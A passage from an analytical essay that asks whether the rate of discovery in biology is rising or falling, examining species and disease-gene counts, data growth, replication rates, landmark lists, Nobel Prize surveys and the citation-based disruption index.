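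Taxonomists can also raise the count by dividing one known species into two. *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* (2026) looks at how long ago pairs of closely related species separated. It found that 22 per cent of all mammal pairs and 27 per cent of all bird pairs had separated less than two million years ago. Among pairs with at least one member described between 1980 and 2010, the figures were 48 and 45 per cent. Many of the recently described mammals and birds are therefore young species that an earlier taxonomist might have treated as local varieties. The problem seems much smaller for amphibians and reptiles, where only about 12 per cent of pairs with a recently described member are that young.

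By contrast, geneticists now link fewer diseases to genes each year than they did in the mid-2010s. *GPAD* (Rahit, Avramovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reads the entries in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases, and finds the paper that first tied each disease to a gene. The program covers 5,236 confirmed links and identifies the right paper about 96 per cent of the time. Geneticists established 88 links a year between 1990 and 2000, about 255 a year between 2012 and 2016, and about 150 a year since 2020.

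The rise followed the arrival of exome sequencing, which reads all the protein-coding parts of a person's DNA at once. Before it, geneticists had to narrow down the gene's location by studying affected families. The decline has several possible causes. The pandemic closed laboratories and clinics, OMIM's curators add new links with a delay, and standards seem to have risen. Rahit and colleagues found that links based on a single patient or family fell by about half after 2015, while links based on two to five patients became more common. Some discoveries may be unpublished because researchers are still looking for a second patient.

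The record for retinal diseases suggests a more lasting slowdown. Geneticists found about 11 new retinal disease genes a year until 2010, then about 26 a year during a peak that lasted until 2018. Since then they have found about eight a year, and only six in 2024, when the pandemic was over and sequencing was cheaper than ever. *RetiGene, a comprehensive gene atlas for inherited retinal diseases* suggests that the undiscovered genes each affect very few people. That would make them harder to find and less important to medicine as a whole.

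People who expect acceleration can easily miss this turn. *Exome/Genome Sequencing in Undiagnosed Syndromes*, a 2023 review, describes an "exponential increase" in new disease genes, with more than 250 a year "for the last few years" compared with a handful before 2010. But Rahit and colleagues' figures show that geneticists were already finding far more than a handful in the 1990s, and that the rate of 250 was several years out of date by 2023.

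The best available measure of how fast protein functions are being discovered is indirect. Sinha, Eisenhaber and colleagues used a program to search papers, abstracts and patents for the names of human genes (*Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space*, 2018). They took a gene's first appearance as a sign that someone had begun to study what it does. The number of protein-coding genes appearing for the first time each year rose through the 1980s and 1990s to 526 in 2000. By 2017 it had fallen to 186, although the yearly number of life-science papers had doubled since 2000. The first drafts of the human genome came out in 2001, and many biologists had expected the full list of genes to make the number of newly studied genes rise.

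This is partly because researchers turned to other molecules. Cells copy some stretches of DNA into RNA that is never translated into protein, and first mentions of these non-coding RNAs rose from 22 in 2000 to 386 in 2017. The two series total 548 in 2000 and 572 in 2017. The discovery rate has therefore held steady if the count includes non-coding RNAs, but has otherwise fallen by almost two-thirds.

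Sinha and colleagues see no scientific reason for the fall in new proteins and suspect that funders discourage difficult work. But the shrinking number of unmentioned genes could account for much of it. Humans have between about 20,000 and 23,000 protein-coding genes, of which 17,824 had appeared in the literature by the end of 2017. If first mentions fell in a straight line from 526 in 2000 to 186 in 2017, they totalled about 6,400. That leaves roughly 9,000 to 12,000 unmentioned genes at the start of 2000 and 2,400 to 5,400 at the start of 2017. Researchers therefore mentioned about 5 or 6 per cent of the remaining genes for the first time in 2000 and between 3 and 8 per cent in 2017, so the rate relative to the number remaining may not have fallen.

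Depletion explains another of their findings less well. They divided one point per paper among the genes it mentioned, so a paper that mentioned two genes equally often added half a point to each. In 2017, about 6,600 proteins that had appeared in the literature still had fewer than ten points, so many remained that could pass that mark. Yet 76 fewer proteins passed ten points that year than in 2000, while the number passing 500 points rose. By 2017, 9 per cent of the proteins accounted for 78 per cent of the literature, and insulin was among the most studied.

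The same thing happened in yeast, whose complete genome was published in 1996. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, found that about 300 yeast genes a year first appeared in papers in the late 1990s, compared with only about 30 a year recently. About 640 of the 6,691 genes had never appeared in a paper about yeast. They also give a plausible explanation for why biologists stay with familiar genes. It takes about 15 years, 30 papers and at least eight million dollars before research on an unknown gene becomes routine. A young scientist's contract usually lasts five years or less, and an unknown gene is a poor basis for a grant application.

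These catalogues show different trends mainly because they differ in how much is left to find. There may be many millions of undescribed species, so taxonomists can keep naming them at an increasing rate for a long time, whereas the list of human proteins is nearly complete. When a new tool produces a burst of findings, how long the burst lasts depends on how much remains to be found, as with the retina. Changes in standards add to the differences, since taxonomists now accept finer distinctions between species while geneticists require evidence from more patients. Calculating a single discovery rate for biology would require deciding how much a new species should count relative to a new disease gene.

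### Effort and ease

A simple model brings rising effort and growing difficulty together. Arbesman (2011), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, proposed that the number of discoveries per year, D, is the product of scientific output, O, and the ease of discovery, E:

D(t) = O(t) × E(t), where E(t) is proportional to e^(−rt)

Output serves as a proxy for effort. It grows nearly exponentially at first and flattens later, as Price expected. The ease of discovery falls by a constant percentage, r, each year. Researchers make more discoveries each year if output grows faster than ease declines, and fewer if it grows more slowly.

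To estimate r, Arbesman used body size as a measure of how easy a species is to discover. Large animals are easier to find than small ones, so the average body mass of newly described mammals should fall as zoologists run out of easy ones to find. From 1760 to 2003 it fell at a rate of 0.0258 a year, halving every 27 years and shrinking by a factor of about 500 over the whole period. Zoologists still described about 250 new mammals a decade. On Arbesman's assumptions, their effort must have grown by about 2.6 per cent a year to keep the discovery rate constant.

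The same arithmetic shows how the literature can grow quickly while progress remains modest. If effort grows by 5 per cent a year and the ease of discovery falls by 2.5 per cent a year, discoveries increase by about 2.4 per cent a year and double roughly every 30 years. This growth rate is constant because multiplying two steady exponentials gives another steady exponential, so the model leads to a singularity only if effort grows hyperbolically.

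The mammal estimate is rough. The curve accounts for only 31 per cent of the variation in size, compared with 93 per cent when Arbesman applied the method to asteroids. A mammal half as heavy also isn't necessarily twice as hard to find. As Arbesman acknowledges, most mammal species are small, so small ones would dominate the later discoveries anyway. Arbesman also makes a mistake in testing the model. The formula gives discoveries per year, but he fits it to the running total of known mammals, so the good fit is weak evidence for the model.

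The later paper *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages* (2025) supports part of the idea: it confirms that taxonomists began describing groups of large-bodied animals sooner. But body size did not predict where future discoveries would come from in the way the theory suggests, partly because caddisflies are fairly large for their place in the data and still have many undescribed species.

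Discovery can also become easier. Arbesman mentions better instruments but models ease as a smooth downward curve, which leaves out sudden improvements like exome sequencing. Naturalists have searched Europe longer and more thoroughly than anywhere else, yet taxonomists describe more than four times as many European animal species a year as they did two centuries ago, according to *New Species in the Old World*. If ease only declined, that rate should be very low by now. The paper attributes the rise to better techniques for collecting specimens and telling them apart, which have so far more than offset the growing difficulty.

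### Data and instruments

Techniques for producing data have improved the most. The table shows five well-known examples, with the average doubling time for each between its two dates.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genomes sequenced per dollar | 1 per $95 million (2001) | 1 per $525 (2022) | 14 months |
| DNA letters in GenBank, the public sequence archive | 680,338 (1982) | 34 trillion (2024) | 20 months |
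| Protein structures worked out by experiment | 100,000 (2014) | 200,000 (2023) | Nearly 9 years |
| Cells in a leading single-cell study | 1 (2009) | 100 million (2025) | 7 months |
| Nerve cells in the largest fully mapped brain or nervous system | 302, in a worm (1986) | 139,255, in an adult fruit fly (2024) | A little over 4 years |

The averages do not show that two of biology's best-known exponential trends, the falling cost of sequencing a genome and the growth of GenBank, slowed over these years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, the source of the sequencing costs, put the cost at about $1,250 in late 2015. Between then and 2022 its halving time was more than five years, though one manufacturer has since advertised a genome for $100. GenBank's doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years by 2022–2024.

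The single-cell figures come from very different experiments. In 2009 Fuchou Tang and colleagues measured which genes were active in one cell from a mouse embryo. The 100 million cells of 2025 belong to Tahoe-100M, a dataset that records how 50 lines of cancer cells respond to about 1,100 drugs. This is a real gain, because a study of one cell could not have compared drugs, but the cells come from only 50 lines and so do not provide 100 million independent facts.

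Protein structures are the clearest example of data growing faster than findings. Experimenters needed more than four decades to deposit their first 100,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank and about nine years for the next 100,000. In July 2022, Google DeepMind and its partners published more than 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI program that works out a protein's shape from its sequence. That is about a thousand for every structure known from experiment, and most of them came out on a single day. Biologists did not learn a thousand times as much about proteins that year, because a predicted shape can only suggest what a protein does, and someone then has to test the suggestion.

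The test can take a long time. Sinha and colleagues compare two proteins in the same molecular machine, which attaches fatty anchors to other proteins. Biologists needed less than three years and five papers to find one of them, locate it in the cell and establish its role. They discovered the other, GAA1, in 1995. Although they knew its sequence throughout, they took until 2014, and another 15 or so papers, to work out that it makes the bond between the anchor and the protein.

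Tantoso and colleagues measured this kind of delay across the yeast genome. Genes that first appeared in the literature in 1965 or later took an average of 6.75 years to accumulate one full paper's worth of attention. The average was the same for genes that first appeared from 2000 onwards, when machines could already measure thousands of genes at once. The true delay for these later genes is probably longer, because the average leaves out those that hadn't reached that point by 2022. Tantoso and colleagues conclude that new technology makes little difference at this stage, and that each gene needs someone to have an ingenious idea about it. Their records end too soon after AlphaFold's release to show whether predicted structures have changed this.

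Even where more data helps directly, each addition helps less than the one before. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so a thousandfold increase in data makes the estimate only about 32 times as precise. Many additions also repeat what an archive already holds. The number of DNA letters in GenBank rose by 73 per cent between its reports for 2023 and 2025, while the number of species represented rose by 15 per cent.

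Data can still let biologists study questions they couldn't study before, as microbial genomes did with the web of descent. But we can't predict when such a result will come by counting DNA letters. The worm's wiring diagram has been complete since 1986, and neuroscientists have been trying to explain the worm's behaviour from it ever since.

### Findings that fail to replicate

All these counts include mistakes. In the most careful check in biomedicine, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from influential cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. They completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the original papers gave too little detail or their authors did not help. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that, of the positive effects they could judge by five criteria, 40 per cent met at least three. The median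 effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the original experiments.

A larger network, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, has since tested more ordinary work. More than 50 laboratories repeated experiments that used one of three common methods, taken from a broad sample of Brazil's biomedical papers. In 2025 they reported that between 15 and 45 per cent of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. Some may have failed to replicate because cells and animals vary between laboratories, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

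If 40 per cent of each year's findings hold up, the number of reliable findings in biology is much smaller than the total but grows at the same rate. Only a change in the share that hold up would make the two growth rates differ. Suppose the number of findings doubles over 14 years. If the share that hold up falls from 60 to 40 per cent over that time, the number of reliable findings rises by only a third. If the share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the number triples. The cancer project covers only three years of publications, so it can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

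The discount should also vary by catalogue. It would be far too large for DNA sequences, which other laboratories can easily check, and for OMIM's confirmed disease genes, which curators admit only on good evidence. Species lists have a different problem, duplicates, because taxonomists sometimes give a new name to a species that already has one. They have had two centuries to remove duplicates from the 1820s but only a few years to remove those from 2020, so they will eventually strike out some of that year's record total. But the total also omits some species that taxonomists had already named, because some descriptions take years to reach the databases.

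## Ranking discoveries by historical lists and Nobel Prizes

One way to avoid weighing a new species against a new disease gene is to leave out small discoveries, as historians do when they list scientific landmarks and committees do when they award Nobel Prizes. Researchers can then count the landmarks in each decade or ask experts which decade's landmarks were greater. Both methods are open to recency bias, the distortion caused by judging recent events differently from old ones.

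### Innovations per head

The best-known count of landmarks found a long decline. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, started from a published history that lists 8,583 important events in science and technology. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided each year's number by the world's population. If technology had no limit, he reasoned, every invention would make the next one easier, and innovations per head would grow exponentially. If people were approaching a limit, the figure would rise and then fall in a bell curve. He fitted this formula, which adjusts a bell curve for population growth:

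r = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of innovations per year per billion people, P is the population in billions and t is the year. With the best-fitting constants (k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832), the curve peaks in 1873. Huebner concluded that people had already developed 85 per cent of the technology that will ever be worth developing and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

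But the discovery rate is the total number of discoveries per year, not the number per person. Multiplying Huebner's formula by the population gives the yearly totals in the last column.

| Year | Population (billions) | Innovations per billion people | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
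| 2024 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 23 |

On Huebner's own curve, the total discovery rate doubled in the century after the supposed peak, but innovations per head fell because the population more than tripled. The total rate turns down only around 1980, and that part of the curve is based on the last quarter-century of a list published in 2004, plus extrapolation. The trend depends heavily on the denominator. Huebner points out that dividing by income per head would make the decline even steeper, as would dividing by anything else that grows faster than population.

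Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, prefer the totals, which show "a massive and rapid increase over time". They also report a correlation of 0.85 between Huebner's list and Isaac Asimov's list of 1,510 great scientists. This partly addresses Ray Kurzweil's objection, made to New Scientist, that Huebner had used an arbitrary list of events, since the compilers' choices were evidently not eccentric. But Asimov was also a twentieth-century writer looking back, so the two lists could agree closely and still share the same recency bias.

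*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), a New Scientist article, collected other replies. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation, and noted that only some of these have improved exponentially. John Smart, who expects a singularity between 2040 and 2080, accepted Huebner's findings but argued that innovation is moving inside machines, where people no longer notice it. A modern car, for example, depends on much automated design that no historian would list. Huebner answered that an innovation too obscure for historians to notice is probably minor. That is reasonable for work from the 1920s, but historians writing in 2004 had had little time to notice work from the 1990s.

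### How lumping produces acceleration

Kurzweil's case for acceleration also relies on lists. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he took milestones from 15 lists, ranging from the origin of life to the computer, and plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened. These intervals shrink steadily towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis had already merged many of the same lists into 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history mathematically, fitted a hyperbola to Modis's series. The fit was almost perfect, and the curve reached infinity in about 2029.

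A steady rate of discovery can produce the same shape. Suppose biologists make one important discovery a year for eight centuries. A historian then divides those centuries into periods that get shorter towards the present, as textbook chapters often do, and picks four milestones for each period. Each early milestone covers many discoveries ("the rise of anatomy"), while each late one covers only a few.

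| Years before the list | Discoveries made | Milestones listed | Discoveries per milestone | Milestones per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–400 | 400 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| 400–200 | 200 | 4 | 50 | 2 |
| 200–100 | 100 | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| 100–50 | 50 | 4 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 50–25 | 25 | 4 | 6.25 | 16 |

The number of milestones per century doubles from each row to the next, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity when the historian finishes the list. A historian who used the same method a century later would find that the singularity had moved a century later too.

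If each milestone is half as old as the one before, a milestone that happened *a* years ago is followed by a wait of *a*/2 years, so milestones arrive at a rate of 2/*a* per year. Korotayev's hyperbola has the same form, a constant divided by the time left until the singularity. Modis's 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the internet, and on average each is a little under half as old as its predecessor. The fitted singularity date is about thirty years later than the list, but only the last few milestones constrain it that precisely, because moving it by thirty years makes almost no difference to the fit for events thousands or millions of years ago.

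Change on Earth has sped up over billions of years, but the milestone charts contain hardly any information about recent biology. Modis grouped the structure of DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy in one milestone, and the sequencing of the human genome with the internet in another.

Modis himself preferred an S-shaped curve. He told Adler that the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. An S-curve and a hyperbola look alike until the S-curve starts to flatten, so the same 28 milestones can support a prediction of either a singularity or a long slowdown.

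Splitting recent events into several entries, like lumping old ones together, makes the recent rate look higher relative to the past. The history that Huebner used has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argues that these entries hide part of the decline, since later missions mostly repeated what the first had shown.

In *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, Peter Turney (1999) adds that the recent past is better recorded than the distant past, and that a larger population contains more innovators. He believes that cultural evolution is accelerating, but concedes that counting innovations is a poor way to prove it. He suggests measuring how quickly new technologies become obsolete, though he admits it is hard to say when a technology's life has ended.

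### How delayed recognition produces decline

Recency bias can also make recent discoveries seem fewer than they are. People often take decades to recognise that a discovery was important, and they then credit it to the year it was made. The most recent decades therefore always have too few recognised discoveries. In this invented example, important discoveries increase by 10 per cent every decade, and a historian draws up a list in 2020.

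| Decade | Important discoveries | Share recognised by 2020 | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 1980s | 110 | 80% | 88 |
| 1990s | 121 | 60% | 73 |
| 2000s | 133 | 35% | 47 |
| 2010s | 146 | 10% | 15 |

Delayed recognition makes steady growth look like a collapse to the historian. A second list, drawn up in 2040, would show this apparent decline starting twenty years later, whereas a real decline would start at the same date in both lists. Huebner's yearly total starts to fall about 24 years before the date of his list, as delayed recognition would lead us to expect. But his count of innovations per person peaks much too early for delayed recognition to explain.

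Charles Murray, a political scientist, tried to avoid this problem in *Human Accomplishment* (2003). According to the essay *Scientific stagnation*, Murray considered only people and results from before 1950 and judged them only from reference works written after that date. In his data, science still peaked in the late 1800s, relative to population. This makes it harder to dismiss Huebner's per-head decline as recency bias, although a reference work from 1960 would have had eighty years of hindsight on a discovery from 1880 and only twenty on one from 1940. The cut-off also leaves out most of molecular biology, including the double helix (1953), the genetic code and genetic engineering.

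In *Information theory and FOOM*, Phil Goetz (2009), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued more generally that progress is slow. Raw scientific output, such as papers, scientists and money spent, doubles every 10 to 15 years. Goetz estimated important knowledge from citations, mentions in histories of science and perceived social change, and concluded that if it grew exponentially at all between 1600 and 1940, it doubled only every 50 to 100 years. At those rates, raw output grew at least tenfold, and perhaps a thousandfold, for each doubling of important knowledge.

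Goetz also cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that important knowledge grows only as the logarithm of raw information. If raw information grows exponentially, important knowledge would then grow by the same amount every year, and the discovery rate would never accelerate. With a doubling time of 50 to 100 years, the discovery rate does accelerate, but slowly. Goetz nevertheless expects an intelligence explosion, because AI might infer far more from existing information than people can.

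A commenter called taw replied that the idea of a slowdown rests on "an extremely common and really obvious fallacy". People recognize a discovery as important only after it has been widely used, taw argued, so they overlook recent discoveries that are not yet in wide use. Another commenter, Perplexed, pointed out that a bad argument for a slowdown doesn't show that there was none. Taw's objection is strong against Goetz's aside that growth may have slowed during the Second World War and again around 1970. It is weak against the estimate for 1600 to 1940, because by 2009 even the latest of those discoveries had had almost seventy years to prove useful.

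### Comparing Nobel-winning discoveries

In 2018 Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen published a survey in The Atlantic that asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which had contributed more to scientific understanding. A physicist might compare the neutron with the afterglow of the Big Bang. According to details quoted in Nanopolitan (2018), an academic's blog, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery to when it was made, not when it won the prize.

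A decade's score is the chance that raters prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade. If all decades were equally good, each would score about 50 per cent. Physicists gave the highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when their predecessors were developing quantum theory.

Biology has no Nobel Prize of its own, and the closest is the prize in physiology or medicine. According to New Things Under the Sun's research review *Science is getting harder*, life scientists rated discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century above those from the first. Their ratings showed no obvious trend from the 1950s to the 1980s, the last decade in the survey.

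This is a better result for biology than physicists gave physics, but New Things Under the Sun argues it still suggests that discovery has become harder. The Nobel committee picks its winners from a pool of candidates, and the best discoveries in a larger pool should be more important. The life-science literature was growing at nearly 5 per cent a year, so it roughly quadrupled in thirty years. If the number of discoveries at every level of importance had also quadrupled, the winners should have become clearly more important. The top few would have become four times as important under the formula N/x from the model of the news threshold, and twice as important under N/x², and raters should have noticed either increase.

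The survey cannot show how many great discoveries there were, because the committee awards at most one prize a year in each field, however many candidates deserve it. If biologists had made twice as many prizeworthy discoveries of about the same importance, the winners would have looked no better. The medicine prize also misses some of biology's largest advances, because CRISPR gene editing (2020) and AlphaFold (2024) won the chemistry prize.

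There are problems with the raters too. They knew roughly when the famous discoveries happened, and older discoveries have had more time to become the foundation for later work. That should have helped the early decades, which makes the higher rating of later medicine more impressive. But scientists may know recent work better. The Wolf Report, a newsletter, objects that raters may have marked a discovery down because they hadn't heard of it. It also says that few pairs can have had even two judges, and that nobody retested the raters to see whether their answers were consistent. These criticisms are hard to settle because, as a reader of Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion found, the article's link to its supplementary material no longer worked.

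The survey's largest gap is the period since 1990. Collison and Nielsen left it out because only three discoveries from those years had yet won a prize, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They called this shortage "itself suggestive", but it may instead reflect slow recognition. Either way, the survey has no data on the decades in which people claim that biology has sped up.

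### The lengthening wait for a prize

Scientists now wait longer for a Nobel Prize than they used to. Cowen and Southwood put the average delay between breakthrough and prize at 15 years in the past and 25 more recently. According to New Things Under the Sun, about 90 per cent of the papers behind the science prizes before the 1970s were less than 20 years old when the prize was awarded, but by 2015 the share was close to 50 per cent. For physiology or medicine, Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* found an average delay of 20 years over the prize's history, with a range from 1 to 56. Recent medicine prizes have mostly taken longer. The 2023 prize, for the chemistry behind mRNA vaccines, came 18 years after the key paper, but the 2024 prize, for microRNA, took 31 years, and the 2025 prize, for the cells that restrain the immune system, took 30.

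In *Science Is Running Out of Things to Discover*, the science journalist John Horgan (2014) takes the lengthening delay between discoveries and their Nobel Prizes as a sign that fewer breakthroughs remain, especially in physics. The argument is that committees would not have to choose such old discoveries if recent ones were as great.

A backlog would also lengthen the delay. Suppose biologists make three prizeworthy discoveries every two years, but the committee can honour only two. After sixty years, thirty discoveries are waiting. If the committee takes them in order, a new one will wait thirty years, even though the rate and quality of discoveries have not changed. If discoveries had accelerated, the queue would be longer. The growing delay is therefore compatible with a declining, steady or accelerating rate of discovery.

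New Things Under the Sun argues that the committees probably don't work through a queue, because about half of the awards still go to recent work. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier received the prize for CRISPR eight years after their main paper, and AlphaFold's developers waited only about four. Committees can evidently act quickly on outstanding work. But they may also be using the remaining prizes to honour older scientists while they are alive, because the rules bar posthumous awards.

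### Biologists on their own field

In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, Horgan also describes a two-day meeting of about twenty people on whether science was slowing down. He reports that the biologists were adamant that discovery was, "if anything, accelerating", and cited CRISPR and optogenetics, a method of controlling nerve cells with light. Horgan replied that genetics and neuroscience were certainly producing findings, "but to what end?" He wrote that gene therapy had been an enormous disappointment and that treatments for mental illness were still primitive.

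The biologists cited tools and Horgan cited treatments, so they were measuring different things, and neither side counted discoveries. The biologists knew their field far better than an outsider could, but they were judging the importance of their own generation's work. Horgan's verdict on gene therapy shows the danger of judging early, because regulators in Britain and the United States approved a CRISPR-based treatment for sickle-cell disease in late 2023, about five years after the article.

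### What a sound list would need

Compilers of a better list would have to fix their criteria before looking at any dates. They could, for instance, make one entry for each question about living things that biologists had previously been unable to answer. A written rule would stop them from splitting recent work into small pieces while lumping a century of anatomy together. They would also have to include everything above a set level of importance, however many entries that produced, because a quota such as four milestones per chapter or one prize per year would hide any change in the number of discoveries.

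The compilers of a list would have to allow every decade's discoveries the same time to gain recognition. If they allowed twenty years, they would judge the 1960s from textbooks and reviews of the 1980s, and the 1990s from those of the 2010s. They would have to ignore anything learned later about the older discoveries, even if it showed that the textbooks had missed something important.

Finally, the raters should not see dates. The compilers could describe each discovery by what people knew before and after it, leaving out names, years and laboratory techniques. Experts would still recognise some discoveries, such as the double helix, so the compilers could ask raters to guess each discovery's date and check whether those they guessed were older got higher marks. The compilers should also show some pairs to several raters, and to the same rater twice, to find out how much of the ranking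 is noise.

If a list compiled in 2026 included only discoveries at least twenty years old, it would stop at 2006, before CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold. A five-year lag would extend it to 2021, but the compilers would then have to judge every earlier discovery by its reputation after five years too. That would exclude Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which biologists largely ignored from 1866 until 1900.

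## Measuring novelty from citations and wording

Experts can compare only a few hundred famous discoveries, and they need decades of hindsight to do it. A computer can score millions of papers for novelty within a few years of publication, based on either how later papers cite them or the words they contain.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, which some researchers call the CD index, measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or along with them. The idea is that when a discovery makes older work obsolete, people who cite the discovery stop citing the older work. To score a paper, researchers collect every later paper, usually from the next five years, that cites it or anything in its reference list. The score is

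D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references.

Suppose there are ten such papers. Five cite only the new paper, two cite both, and three cite only the references. The score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. The table shows this case and five variations.

| Case | i | j | k | Score |
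|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All ten cite only the new paper | 10 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| All ten cite both | 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| The new paper has one more reference, which 90 other papers also cite | 5 | 2 | 93 | 0.03 |
| Three of the original five cite that extra reference too | 2 | 5 | 93 | −0.03 |
| A database loses the new paper's reference list | 7 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

A paper scores +1 if everyone who cites it ignores its sources and nobody cites the sources alone. Researchers call such a paper disruptive. It scores −1 if everyone who cites the paper or its sources cites both, and it is then called consolidating because it has reinforced the older work. The last three rows describe the same discovery as the first, but one extra reference or a clerical error changes its score.

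*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) shows that a paper's score depends mainly on how its citations compare with those of its own most-cited reference. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. Its most-cited reference was Pauling and Corey's rival triple-helix model, which the double helix replaced. Most papers score very close to zero because they are cited far less than their most-cited reference. Among 22 million papers with ten or more citations, the median paper's top reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself.

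The index measures how far a paper replaces earlier work, so an important paper can score low. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, in the bottom 6 per cent. John Gurdon's 1958 report of frogs cloned from the nuclei of body cells, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize, scores only 0.08. Still, the scores often match expert judgment. When Lingfei Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name papers that broke with earlier work, their choices averaged 0.21, which is in the top 1 per cent.

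### The reported decline

A 2023 Nature study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score of papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field. In the life sciences and medicine, it fell from 0.21 to almost zero while the number of papers per year rose from about 16,000 to more than 510,000, according to Popular Science's *‘Disruptive’ science is slowing*. The average score of patents for drugs and medical inventions fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

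Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) reports that the decline in disruptiveness was greatest in the social sciences and least in the life sciences. That is true in absolute points, with the social sciences falling from 0.52 to 0.04, but in percentage terms the social sciences declined least. The life sciences lost fewer points because they started from a lower score. Their score fell fastest before about 1980.

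Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed nearly constant. The two findings are compatible because life-science papers became about 32 times as numerous, so if the number of highly disruptive ones stayed constant, their share of the total would fall by 97 per cent. If we take the index at face value and count only highly disruptive papers as discoveries, the discovery rate neither accelerated nor declined.

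### Missing references and longer reference lists

The first major challenge concerned papers with no references in the database. Such a paper can't have any j or k papers, so it scores +1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly +1 in the 2023 study's data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published chart of scores. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. The same happened in a set of 1.6 million papers from PubMed.

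Holst and colleagues ran further tests on SciSciNet, an open database in which most +1 papers had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did list references in the original document. They concluded that the falling average mostly reflected better record-keeping, since databases are missing fewer reference lists for recent papers than for old ones.

Papers scoring +1 were only 4.3 per cent of the 2023 sample, but they added 0.043 to its average score. Park's team later gave the average as 0.040, so on these figures the other papers averaged slightly below zero.

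The second challenge applies even to perfect records. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) attributes the decline to longer reference lists. The average paper in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. A longer list raises k because it gives later papers more things to cite, and a larger k pushes the score towards zero whatever the balance of i and j. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), simulated papers with ever longer reference lists reproduced both the size and the speed of the reported decline. In the 2024 simulations, the decline reversed once the lists stopped growing.

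Petersen and colleagues also found a natural experiment in the journal PNAS, which published some articles in a longer, online-only format between 2011 and 2015. Apart from their length, these were much like its other articles, but they averaged 57 references instead of 41. The longer articles' scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the number of references, authors and citations, and found no trend larger than noise. They also cite work by Bentley and colleagues, who adjusted the index for the growth of the literature and found that disruptiveness rose from the early 1990s to 2013. Among studies of science as a whole that use the index, Bentley's result is the most direct support for acceleration.

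### The replies and the exchange in Nature

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered the first challenge using their critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references as a separate group. The predicted disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They say this drop is as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. But the average Nobel-winning paper scores only 0.131, so the difference is small on a scale from −1 to +1.

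In another test, which excluded every paper without references, the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because so many papers have nearly the same score that a tiny change can move one past millions of others.

Their criticism of the SciSciNet data is stronger. About a fifth of the sample that they could check was not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series, none of which would be expected to cite earlier work. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Missing references therefore distorted the original study less than the sample of 100 suggests, though they don't explain the 972,161 papers at +1.

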